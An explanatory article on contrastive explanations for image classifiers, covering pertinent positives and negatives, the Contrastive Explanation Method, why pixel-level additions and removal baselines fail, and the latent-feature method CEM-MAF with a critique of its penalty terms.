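# Adding features to images through latent representations for contrastive explanations

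## What is a contrastive explanation, and what does it mean to add a feature?

A contrastive explanation shows why a model gave one answer rather than another. For an image classifier, which scores a picture for each of several classes, it identifies what in the picture was enough for the winning class and what is missing that would have changed the result. For example, a handwritten 3 is classified as a 3 partly because it has no stroke where a 5 would have one. To find out which absences matter, researchers add things to the picture and run the classifier again, so they need to define "adding". For white digits on a black background, it means making some pixels brighter. Adding is much harder to define for colour photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Since 2019, researchers have defined additions to photographs through latent features, which a neural network learns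 from a large collection of images.

### Why this rather than that?

Contrastive explanation comes from the philosophy of science. Every event has many causes, and only some of them explain it to the person who asks. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant there may blame on the drought and a World Health Organization official on the government's failure to store food. Lipton says they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the failure to store food explains why it happened in India rather than in some other country. Lipton calls what follows "rather than" the foil, and holds that a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Such answers are shorter and often more useful. A full list of the causes of black smoke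 from a car would include many that also keep the car running, so removing one of them might only stop the engine. The answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is far more likely to help the owner find the fault.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and put contrast first among four findings that, in Miller's view, most AI researchers did not know about. In one of the survey's examples, someone asks why an image classifier labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". An answer need only mention the six legs, not the eyes, wings or stingers. Most of the philosophers and psychologists in the survey hold that every why-question has a foil, the alternative it asks about, even if it is unstated. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They argue that people who are curious about how a fact fits into the world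 want an unbroken chain of causes and have no foil in mind. This objection seems to matter little for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes, so another class can always serve as the foil.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, brought the idea to neural networks with two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the model's answer. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the answer if they were added. In the paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, and a doctor will most likely diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever fit both illnesses, but the absence of sputum and chills distinguishes them.

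The first definition works only if "by themselves" means "with everything else absent". Cough, cold and fever also fit pneumonia, so they are enough for flu only in a patient who has no other symptoms, and therefore no sputum. Similarly, Dhurandhar and colleagues test a pertinent positive by blanking out the rest of the image, and the classifier responds to the blank areas too.

A pertinent negative also differs from the negative evidence in a heat map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the classifier's answer. That evidence counts against the answer, while the absence of a pertinent negative supports it. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect such absences to matter most when classes are similar, as flu and pneumonia are. For classes as different as a microwave and an airplane, there would be too many absences for a reader to take in.

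### The Contrastive Explanation Method

Their method turns the search for a pertinent negative into a minimisation problem. Let x₀ be the original picture, and let δ (delta) be an array of the same size that holds the change to each pixel. The altered picture is x₀ + δ, and a computer searches for the δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

c · L + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

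The first term, L, is a hinge loss, and it pushes the picture out of its class. Take the altered picture's score for the original class, s_original, and the highest score among all the other classes, s_rival. Then

L = max(s_original − s_rival, −κ).

L is positive while the original class is ahead, and it falls as the lead shrinks. Once the rival leads by the margin κ (kappa), widening its lead doesn't lower L any further.

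The next two terms form the elastic-net penalty, which keeps the change small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and it tends to make most of them exactly zero, so few pixels change. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares, so it penalizes any single large change heavily.

The last term encourages realistic images. AE stands for an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller code and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on real digits reconstructs digits well and other patterns badly, so a large gap between a picture and its reconstruction suggests that the picture does not look like a digit. The weights c, β and γ set the relative importance of the terms, and γ is zero when no good autoencoder exists.

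A pertinent negative can only add to the image because of a restriction that is separate from the sum. No entry of δ may be below zero, so pixels can get brighter but not darker. At every step, the solver moves δ in a direction that lowers the sum, shrinks every entry towards zero, and then enforces the restriction by resetting any entry outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For a pertinent positive, δ may contain only what is already in the image, and the classifier receives δ alone on a black background. L now favours a higher score for the original class than for any other.

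Dhurandhar and colleagues also cite this restriction to distinguish their method from the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that people don't notice or find meaningless, but that change the model's answer. They acknowledge that the techniques are much the same, but an attacker may add and remove at once. It is unclear how much protection the restriction gives, since a scatter of faint bright specks is also an addition, and only the autoencoder term discourages it.

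Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself as it would have been had the outcome been different, but that nobody can run this experiment on people or famines. Anyone can run it on a classifier, but many different pictures would be classified as something other than a 3, and the penalties on δ determine which of them becomes the explanation.

Since s_rival is the best score among all the other classes, the method uses the class that is easiest to reach as the foil, but the person asking may have had another in mind. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg had 200 people read short scenes and judge which alternative a question implied. For example, "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why Sally rather than Frank, why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The choices followed other participants' judgements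 of what could have happened instead (a correlation of 0.82) more closely than judgements of what was most similar to the actual event (0.62). Everyday scenes are very different from digit classifiers, but people evidently don't always mean the nearest alternative.

### How a 3 becomes a 5

The simplest demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures of handwritten digits. Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a classifier that was trained on 60,000 of these pictures and got 99.4% of test digits right. Black pixels are empty, and brightening a pixel adds something to the picture. For one picture of a 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top changed the classifier's answer to 5. The absence of that line is therefore part of why the classifier called the digit a 3.

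IBM's demonstration notebook, *CEM MNIST*, gives the scores for a case of this kind. The original picture scores 19.4 as a 3 and 14.4 as a 5, so it already looked rather like a 5. With κ at 0.9 and c at 10, the first term starts at 10 × (19.4 − 14.4 + 0.9), or about 58.5 with unrounded scores. (The code adds κ to the loss so that its lower bound is zero, which does not change the solution.) After the addition, the picture scores 13.5 as a 3 and 13.8 as a 5. This lead of 0.3 is short of the 0.9 margin, possibly because the notebook also switches off very faint additions. The pertinent positive, classified on its own, scores 4.9 as a 3 and at most 1.2 as any other digit.

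The search log also shows that the result depends heavily on the weights. With c at 10, the solver did not change the picture. With c at 100 it overshot, and the leading rival scored 28.5 against 9.2 for the 3. The program therefore tries nine values of c in turn, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. The user still has to choose the other weights, and the notebook, for example, weights ‖δ‖₁ ten times as heavily for its pertinent negative as the 2018 experiments did. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide, *Contrastive Explanation Method*, lists this sensitivity among the technique's limitations, along with the need to run a new optimisation for every picture.

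The explanations of the digits grew larger when the method used an autoencoder. Without it, a small piece of the tail was enough for the classifier to still recognize a 2, but with it the method kept a thicker tail and much of the curve. The line that turns a 4 into a 9 also became more pronounced. Dhurandhar and colleagues find the larger explanations easier to interpret, and they probably are, but some of what the viewer sees is there to make the picture look like a digit and was not needed to get the classifier's answer.

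In the 2018 experiments, every pertinent positive kept its class and every pertinent negative changed it, on all three datasets. Since the search optimises for this, the result shows little more than that the solver works. Experts also judged explanations for 45 company invoices that a network had sorted by risk of fraud. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, while two established methods reached 86.6% and 88.2% for features that were present. However, invoice features already have names, such as whether the vendor is on a list of risky vendors. For the digits, Dhurandhar and colleagues offer example pictures and their own interpretation of them.

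### Pertinent negatives and counterfactuals

A pertinent negative is a close relative of the counterfactual, an altered input that gets a different answer. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, define the closest counterfactual as the input that minimises a loss for missing the desired class plus a penalty for distance from the original. Nothing in that definition restricts the direction of change. A counterfactual for the 3 may add a stroke at the upper left and also erase the curve at the upper right, which is how most people would turn a 3 into a 5. A pertinent negative must leave the curve alone. (The names are not secure in the literature. Artelt and colleagues at one point give "pertinent positive" as another word for a counterfactual, and soon afterwards use it in the usual sense.)

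Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, drop the add-only rule and treat a pertinent negative as a counterfactual with a small ‖δ‖₁. This lets them use fast solvers that come with mathematical guarantees for simple models, but the resulting explanation may not identify anything the input lacked. In their example, a bank's system rejects a loan because the applicant repaid the last loan late, has a second credit card and does not earn enough. The missing income is the pertinent negative, but a counterfactual could remove the second card instead.

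They also note that the pertinent positive can be empty, which happens when an input with every feature switched off already gets the same class. In that case they suggest reporting only the pertinent negative. This could happen with digits. In the notebook's log, an entirely black picture scores −0.1 as a 3 but 1.0 as some other digit, so the pertinent positive for that other digit might be empty.

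### Classifiers, generators and the data manifold

Richer images require a few more concepts. The classifier, written f, is the model being explained, and it stays fixed throughout. Nearly all possible pixel arrays look like static on a television screen, and the small region containing realistic images is called the data manifold. The autoencoder term only pulls an image towards that region, whereas a generator produces images in or near it from the start.

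A generator produces an image from a latent representation, written z, which is a list of learned numbers usually much shorter than the list of pixels. Generators come in several kinds. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a decoder that learns to turn values of z, including new ones drawn at random, into plausible images. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. In each case, a change to z can alter many pixels together, so a face can gain a whole pair of glasses rather than a few bright dots.

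The last concept is the shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier may learn to respond to the grass. An explanation that adds only grass to a picture would reveal this if the classifier then answers "cow".

The Contrastive Explanation Method cannot do this, because it needs a pixel value that means "nothing here". Seldon's *CEM*, the documentation for a software version of the method, warns that such a value is often hard to find. Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested that the most common or the median pixel value might work for colour images. Within a year, five of those seven researchers concluded in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) that it is unclear what the value would be in colour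 images with rich structure. Making pixels brighter may just spoil such an image. They also point out that even when the altered image looks real, the added part may not be something a person could name.

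## Why do pixels fail as the features to add or remove?

Pixels have no value that means "nothing here," and nobody can name the additions made with them. Thousands of invisible additions can also combine to change the classifier's prediction, and removing pixels is as hard to define as adding them.

### No colour means "nothing here"

In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed using the median or most common pixel value as "no signal", so that any move away from that value counts as an addition. They did not test the idea, since their three datasets contained digits, invoices and measurements of brain activity.

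Neither the most common pixel value nor the median reliably represents "no signal". In a photograph of a gull against a clear sky, the most common value is blue, and "no signal" seems a fair description of the sky. If the gull fills most of the frame, however, the most common value is the white of its feathers, and the sky counts as an addition to the bird. The median can even be a colour that appears nowhere in the picture. In a flag with equal stripes of pure red, green and blue, only a third of the pixels contain any red, so the median for red is zero. The same holds for green and blue, so the median colour is black.

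Moving away from the median does not always add anything, either. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a white cloud with a brightness of 230 is 102 steps from a median of 128. Darkening the cloud to 20 puts it 108 steps away, so this counts as an addition under the rule, even though it removes the cloud.

The other option is to keep the rule for digits, which only lets pixels get brighter. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, the final version of their 2019 paper, that the background of a colour image may be any colour, and that an object darker than its background vanishes when its pixels are brightened to match. If a black cat with a brightness of 30 is in front of a white wall with a brightness of 240, adding 210 to every pixel of the cat leaves a blank wall. No entry of δ is negative, so by the method's definition this edit removes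 nothing, and the explanation would be that the classifier answered "cat" because some white pixels were absent. Counting darker pixels as additions would work for this photograph but fail for a white cat on a black sofa, and neither direction works for a black cat with white paws.

### Additions that nobody can name

Even a reliable value for "nothing here" would not be enough. Luss and colleagues compared the pixel method with their own on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures of clothes and shoes on black backgrounds. One classifier sorted clothes into six classes and another sorted shoes into three. The 2018 method brightened pixels, while the new one changed features that a VAE had learned, such as the length of a sleeve or heel. Their paper shows six items:

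| Original class | Class after adding pixels | Class after adding latent features | Latent features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | shirt | shirt | sleeve, fabric |
| Trousers | none found | coat | sleeve, fabric |
| Dress | shirt | T-shirt | fabric |
| Sandal | sneaker | sneaker | fabric |
| Sneaker | sandal | ankle boot | heel, fabric |
| Sandal | sneaker | ankle boot | heel |

The pixel method changed five of the six classifications, but Luss and colleagues report that it usually does so by altering a few pixels, and that people can hardly tell the result from the original. They could not say why the sneaker was now classified as a sandal. This result is especially odd because a sandal has less material than a sneaker, but the method could only brighten pixels, so it could not have removed any part of the shoe.

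For the trousers, the pixel method found no contrast that added reasonably few pixels. It doesn't fail on all trousers, since Luss and colleagues show it turning three pairs into two shirts and a dress in the February 2020 version of the paper. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it can't establish how often either method fails.

The pixel results are accurate in that a very small change does make the classifier output "sandal", but nobody could put the missing feature into words. The latent additions are easy to describe, though they are probably much larger than the classifier required. For example, brightening a few pixels was enough to change a sandal's classification to sneaker, while the latent method gave the sandal a new upper.

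### Many tiny changes add up

The barely visible edits to the shoes resemble adversarial examples, and a short calculation shows why large images are especially open to them. Suppose a linear score measures how far a rival class is ahead of the original one:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Each x is one colour value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that the classifier gives it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values. Now move each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then helps the rival. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score rises by

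150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Nobody would notice a change of one brightness step, yet the resulting score shift of 5.9 would have been enough to change the classification in IBM's notebook from 3 to 5, because the 3 led by 5.0. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, they would typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against changes deliberately aligned with its weights. The aligned shift also depends on the number of values. A 28-by-28 grey digit has only 784, so with weights of the same size the shift would be 0.03.

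Forbidding removals does not prevent this. If half the weights are positive, brightening only the values with positive weights by one step raises the score by about 2.95. A second step, still invisible, brings the total to 5.9.

The penalties on size don't prevent invisible disturbances either. When every value moves by 1/255, the absolute changes sum to about 590 and their squares to 2.3. Painting a white square 20 pixels wide onto a black area changes 1,200 values by 1 each, so both sums are 1,200. The elastic-net penalty is therefore lower for the invisible disturbance, although only the white square is a feature a person could identify.

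Neural networks are not linear, but for small steps they are often close enough. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe how a search for a counterfactual can collapse into a well-known attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method. For a score s that the attacker wants to raise, it computes

x_adv = x + η · sign(∇s).

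The gradient ∇s replaces the weights. It shows whether slightly increasing each value would raise or lower the score, and η sets the step size. Oueslati and colleagues require a counterfactual image to change the answer, stay close to the original and look plausible to a person. A plain search over pixels measures only the first two requirements, and an adversarial example meets both.

One remedy is to train the classifier to resist such attacks, which makes the edits more meaningful. But Oueslati and colleagues note that these classifiers are often much less accurate, and the explanation then applies to the retrained classifier, not the original. Another remedy is to search only among images that a generator can produce, which excludes most of this noise but not every adversarial edit.

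### Removing pixels leaves marks of its own

A pertinent positive has to be enough for the classification on its own, so finding one means removing the rest of the picture. Many heat maps also depend on removal. Deleting a word from a sentence is easy, but an image classifier usually needs a value at every position, so researchers replace the unwanted pixels with a stand-in called a baseline, such as black, grey, blur or noise.

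Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, explain why a fixed stand-in is risky with a medical example. A blood sugar level of zero does not mean that the measurement is missing; it means that the patient is dying. They then examined integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel as follows:

importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope between x′ and x).

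Here x′ is the baseline image, and the slope measures how strongly the classifier's score responds to the pixel along a straight path from the baseline to the real image. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets (0 − 0) times the slope, which is zero. The heat map therefore gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale, however much the classifier relies on them. If the baseline is any other single colour, pixels of that colour get zero importance for the same reason.

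Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternative baselines on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. For each baseline, they removed the pixels ranked highest and measured how far the score fell. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most, but a blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Because the test also has to replace the missing pixels with something, it can't settle which baseline is right, and they did not name a best one.

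*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that the ranking of explanation methods depends on the baseline even for a linear classifier. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise. For example, a dark pixel might have value 0.1 and weight 0.02, and a bright one value 0.9 and weight 0.01. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.002 and 0.009, so the bright pixel seems more important. Adding noise of 0.5 to each raises the score by 0.010 and 0.005, so the dark pixel seems more important.

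They also tested whether 11 baselines removed information from pictures while keeping them similar to the training data, as two large image classifiers process them. No baseline did both well. The classifiers confidently assigned a class to most pictures that contained only the baseline. Picard and colleagues got a better compromise by adjusting a picture until the network's last internal layer was close to zero, but the result looked very different from one network to the next. The picture that counts as empty evidently depends on the classifier, and a patch that looks empty to a person may be evidence for some class. Many implementations still use a baseline of zeros by default, although it is "often pathological", according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which adds that the average of the data can be highly atypical too.

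### Filling the gap with something plausible

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, changed the question. They asked what the classifier would answer, on average, if it had not been shown a region and had to allow for everything that might plausibly be there:

p(class | rest) = average of p(class | rest, fill), over fills that suit the rest.

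A generator can fill in the removed pixels. Chang and colleagues compared three simple replacements (the average colour, blur and random noise) with three that use the surrounding pixels (a local average, a VAE and a GAN). On 1,971 photographs, the GAN version highlighted the least area outside the box that marked the object. On another 1,533, lowering the classifier's score by a given amount took the fewest pixels when they were removed in the order the GAN version ranked them.

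The box test assumes that the classifier looks at the object, so a heat map that correctly showed the classifier relying on grass would score badly. The removal test filled the gaps with the same GAN, which may favour the heat maps made with it, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, but the local average and the VAE also beat the simple stand-ins on that test. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added a generator of this kind to three existing heat-map methods. All three improved on measures of accuracy and became less sensitive to their settings.

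Chang and colleagues also found more stray marks in their heat maps when they searched for a small region whose replacement would lower the original class's score than when they searched for one that would preserve it. They suspect that lowering the score is too easy because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes is enough, and adversarial examples exploit the same freedom. A search for a pertinent negative has this freedom too, since it can end in any rival class.

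Filling removed pixels with what was probably there can hide whether a classifier used them, and better generators will not remove this limit. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. To test whether the snow matters, the user removes it, but the generator fills the gap with more snow because the husky is still in the image. The score barely changes, so the snow appears to be irrelevant. If the user removes the dog instead, the generator may paint snow there too, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

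### Classifiers respond to the mask

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the stand-in for missing pixels affects a network's answer. They blacked out patches 16 pixels square in photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. The network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they covered. With half of each image covered, its answers shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that could reasonably describe a grid of black squares. Even with a quarter covered, most of its answers had little to do with the original subject.

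This bias can make explanations almost meaningless. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that hides different combinations of regions and scores each region by its effect on the answer. They filled the hidden regions with each of eight colours in turn and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. In another test, covering the regions LIME ranked highest changed the network's answer about as quickly as covering those ranked highest at random.

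Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing reduced the problem. Jain and colleagues preferred a vision transformer, a network that takes an image as a set of patches, because they could leave patches out without needing a stand-in. Its prediction stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing, and when it did change, the new prediction was usually still related to the subject.

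Blacking out patches can bias transformers too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show one that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then answers "healthy" once black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. Without changing the network, they correct its class scores with the formula Ws + b, where s is the list of scores and W and b are numbers fitted to pairs of masked and complete images. Across medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output. However, the fitting treats the network's answer for the complete scan as the right answer for the masked one, even if the mask hides the tumour. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from learning which classes the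 network predicts too rarely when inputs are masked.

Leaving patches out is the most convincing of these solutions, but it can't add features. A transformer can process a photograph of a dog without the patches that show its snout, but restoring patches can't give the dog a collar it never wore. Someone has to decide what the collar looks like and draw it to fit the rest of the picture.

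## How can addition be defined with latent features?

Luss and colleagues use two kinds of network. A generator draws the collar so that it fits the dog, and attribute functions measure what the picture contains before and after the edit. Each attribute function gᵢ takes a picture and returns a number that rises as one concept, such as bangs or heavy makeup, becomes more pronounced. An edit counts as an addition if it raises at least one of these numbers and lowers none. The functions are called monotonic because their output rises with the concept, and the method is named Contrastive Explanations Method using Monotonic Attribute Functions (CEM-MAF) after them.

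### A rule about concepts

Let x₀ be the original picture and x the edited one. The generator D makes x from a latent representation z, so x = D(z). The edited picture is a pertinent negative if the classifier gives it a new class and

gᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x₀) for every concept i,

with as few of the numbers as possible above their original values. Luss and colleagues suggest that a user could also set a threshold for each concept and ignore smaller rises.

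This rule doesn't need a pixel value that means "nothing here". Brightening a black cat until it disappears into a white wall counted as an addition under the 2018 definition, but the new definition excludes it because it would lower the number for "cat". The rule only protects the concepts on the list, so an edit that removes the cat's whiskers can still count as a pure addition if no function measures whiskers.

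The list of attributes depends on the data. In May 2019, Luss and colleagues tested the first version of the method on faces and clothes, and they later added skin lesions. The faces come from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. A ResNet-50 network sorts them into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. For each of 11 labelled attributes, the researchers trained a small network to output 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent. Four of the 11 are hair colours (black, brown, blonde and grey), and the others are bangs, heavy makeup, lipstick, high cheekbones, narrow eyes, bags under the eyes and an oval face. The list omits smiling, age and sex because, as Luss and colleagues explained in the February 2020 version, it would be useless to say that a face is classified as smiling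 because it is smiling. The generator was a GAN that other researchers had already trained on faces.

The other two collections, the ISIC archive of skin lesions and Fashion-MNIST, have no such labels. A smaller network sorts the lesions into seven classes, including melanoma, a cancer, and nevus, an ordinary mole. For both collections, the VAE that generates the images also supplies the concepts. The researchers trained it to keep its latent numbers uncorrelated, looked at what each number controlled, and selected the ones that seemed relevant to the classes. For lesions they used 10 of the 32 numbers, which describe size, roundness, darkness and how well defined the border is. For Fashion-MNIST they used four of 16, which describe sleeve length, shoe mass, heel length and waist size. The attribute function gᵢ is then the latent number itself, or its negative if lower values mean more of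 the concept. The trained networks and the latent numbers may not measure what their names suggest.

### The objective for pertinent negatives

As in the 2018 method, a computer looks for the explanation by minimising a sum, which now has five terms:

γ Σᵢ max(gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x), 0) + β Σᵢ |gᵢ(x)| + c · L + η‖x₀ − x‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂²

Here z₀ is the latent representation of the original picture. The letters β and γ have different roles than in the 2018 formula.

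The term with γ is a deletion penalty. If the number for bangs drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the penalty adds γ × 0.5, and if the number rises, it adds nothing. The term with β is a sparsity penalty, intended to limit how many attributes the edit adds. It sums the absolute values of the edited picture's attributes.

L is the same hinge loss as before, with the margin κ.

The last two terms keep the edited picture close to the original in both its pixels and its latent values. Without these terms, the generator could produce a different person against a different background, as long as the attributes and the new class were right, because 11 attributes describe very little of a face. The method omits the autoencoder term used in the 2018 method because a generator now produces every candidate.

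Luss and colleagues set η and ν to 1 throughout. They tried 1 and 100 for γ and chose 100 because it better enforced the ban on deletions. They tried six values of β from 0.001 to 100 and chose 100 for faces, 1 for lesions and 0.01 for Fashion-MNIST. The margin κ, a difference in confidence, is 0.02 for faces and 0.05 for the rest, so the classifier has to be only two percentage points more confident in a face's new class than in its old one.

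In one example from the February 2020 version, the sparsity penalty changed both the length of the explanation and the foil. Without the penalty, the search added brown hair, makeup and bangs to a young smiling man, and the classifier predicted an old smiling woman. With it, the search added a single attribute, and the classifier predicted a young man who is not smiling. The first image helps explain why the classifier did not predict "old woman" for the original, and the second why it did not predict "not smiling".

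### The search

The paper writes the problem as a search over pictures, but the program searches over z, which is equivalent because every candidate picture comes from some z. At each step, the program generates D(z), runs the classifier and the attribute functions on it, computes how each latent number affects the sum, and changes z slightly to reduce the sum. This requires access to the classifier's internals. Luss and colleagues leave to future work the case where a user can only submit pictures and see the classifier's outputs.

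The sum has no single slope at its corners, for example where an attribute is exactly at its original value, so the researchers use subgradient descent, which can use any slope between those on the two sides. The 2018 solver could set most pixel changes to exactly zero because its penalty applied directly to those changes. Here the penalty applies to g(D(z)), a complicated function of z, so that technique can't be used, and attributes that play no part in the explanation can still drift a little.

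The program makes nine runs of 1,000 steps each. The weight c starts at 1. The program multiplies it by ten after a run that finds no pertinent negative and halves it after a run that finds one. Among the pictures that score at least as high for their new class as the original did for its old one, the program returns the one whose z is closest to z₀.

This choice ignores the attributes, so the search could pass through an image that satisfied the rule and still return one that broke it.

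Luss and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning, but point out that a user can tune them once for a classifier and then explain any number of its answers. The search for c still has to start over for each picture.

### Making an old man smile

AIX360, IBM's open-source library of explanation methods, includes a notebook that applies CEM-MAF to one face from CelebA. The photograph shows a man whom the classifier labels old and not smiling. It numbers the classes by adding 4 for male, 2 for smiling and 1 for young, so this is class 4. The notebook gives the following scores for the four male classes:

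| Class | Original picture | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4: old, not smiling | 4.73 | −0.63 |
| 5: young, not smiling | −3.31 | −5.62 |
| 6: old, smiling | −3.06 | 7.75 |
| 7: young, smiling | −4.12 | 0.41 |

All four female classes score below −3.5 in both pictures. The classifier now classifies the man as "old, male, smiling", and the program reports "Added High_Cheekbones". According to this explanation, he was classified as unsmiling partly because he lacks high cheekbones.

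That is reasonable, since a smile pushes the cheeks up, but it is also a nearly circular explanation of why he is not smiling. In a similar example from the paper, Luss and colleagues observe that the mouth also became longer, as in a closed-mouth smile. No attribute function measures the mouth, so "high cheekbones" may be the closest available name for a change to the whole lower face.

The notebook uses simpler settings than the paper. It adds a twelfth attribute, a pointy nose, keeps c at 10, and runs once for 250 steps. Its margin κ is 5 because it works with raw scores. For the edited picture, the new class scores 8.38 higher than the original class, well above that margin.

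The search overshot at first, according to a log of every tenth step. At the first logged step, the highest-scoring other class already scored 5.02 against −2.74 for class 4, and the squared pixel distance from the photograph was 7,022. The search spent most of the run bringing the face back towards the photograph, and by step 230 the distance had fallen to 1,114. That is still a typical difference of about 22 brightness levels out of 255 across the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 picture.

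A difference of that size affects what the result means. If the generator could have reproduced the photograph exactly, leaving it unedited would have incurred a penalty of 10 × (4.73 + 3.06 + 5), or about 128, for failing to change the class, plus a sparsity penalty of up to 1,200 if all 12 attributes were fully present. That total of at most 1,328 is below the lowest value in the log, 1,575, so making no edit would have scored better on the method's own objective than any logged edit. The paper assumes that the generator can reproduce the original, x₀ = D(z₀), but in this example it apparently could not do so closely. A user who compares the two pictures therefore sees the added cheekbones together with whatever the generator failed to reproduce.

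The log also fits poorly with the paper's rule for choosing which picture to return. The first logged step has a top score of 5.02, which is high enough to qualify, and a squared latent distance of 20, while every later one is at least 265. But the returned picture has different scores, so either the program found a closer picture between two logged steps or it chooses in another way.

### Why deleting bangs can cost nothing

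One of the paper's examples breaks the rule. The original image shows a young woman who is not smiling, and the classifier labels the edited image as a young man who is not smiling. The explanation lists a single hair colour as added and bangs as removed. Luss and colleagues explain that this can happen because they enforce the rule through penalties, which the search can override. The weights they report for faces make this especially easy.

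Suppose an attribute falls from a to b, where neither is below zero. The deletion penalty rises by γ(a − b). The sparsity penalty falls by β(a − b), because it depends on the level of the attribute and not on its increase. The net cost of the deletion is therefore

(γ − β)(a − b).

For faces, γ and β are both 100, so removing bangs completely, from 1 to 0, adds 100 to one penalty and takes 100 off the other, for a net change of zero. Giving bangs to a face without them adds the full 100. The two penalties together therefore favour deletion over addition, the reverse of what the definition requires. The pixel and latent distances still discourage removing bangs, but the hinge loss can outweigh them if the removal moves the classifier towards "male".

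The picture with the missing bangs already appears in the February 2020 version, where Luss and colleagues say they also tried β = 0 for faces. If this picture came from such a run, the search deleted the bangs even though doing so did add a penalty of up to 100.

The supplement to the final version suggests increasing β to allow more attributes, presumably by mistake, since a larger β increases the penalty for each addition. For faces, it would also raise β above γ, so every deletion would lower the sum.

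The log of the AIX360 notebook, which also sets both weights to 100, is consistent with this calculation. It prints only one of the two attribute penalties, but the other can be found by subtracting the printed terms from the total. Between steps 100 and 140, one penalty falls from 104 to 36 and the other rises from 87 to 147. Their sum barely changes, as expected if the search can restore or delete attributes with almost no net penalty. Both penalties are also above zero at all 25 logged steps, so whichever one measures deletions, some attribute was below its original level each time. Part of that loss may come from the generator's imperfect copy of the face.

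There is a simple repair. A sparsity penalty of the form

β Σᵢ max(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x₀), 0)

applies only to increases, so a deletion would always cost γ per unit. The program could also discard any candidate in which an attribute had fallen by more than a set amount. Luss and colleagues name better enforcement of the constraints as a direction for future work.

A strict rule against lowering any attribute's number would create a different problem, because some attributes exclude each other. Turning brown hair black raises one number and lowers another, so the rule would forbid it, and a search could at most add a second colour alongside the first. The woman who lost her bangs originally had black hair with brown highlights. "A single hair colour" is listed as an addition in her explanation, but it is not among the 11 attributes, and she most likely gained it by losing the brown. If so, both changes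 in the explanation are deletions.

### Attributes that can be negative

For lesions and clothes, gᵢ is a latent number that the researchers varied between −3 and 3 to see what it controlled. The sparsity penalty has a different effect here because it depends only on magnitude, so it pulls both positive and negative numbers towards zero.

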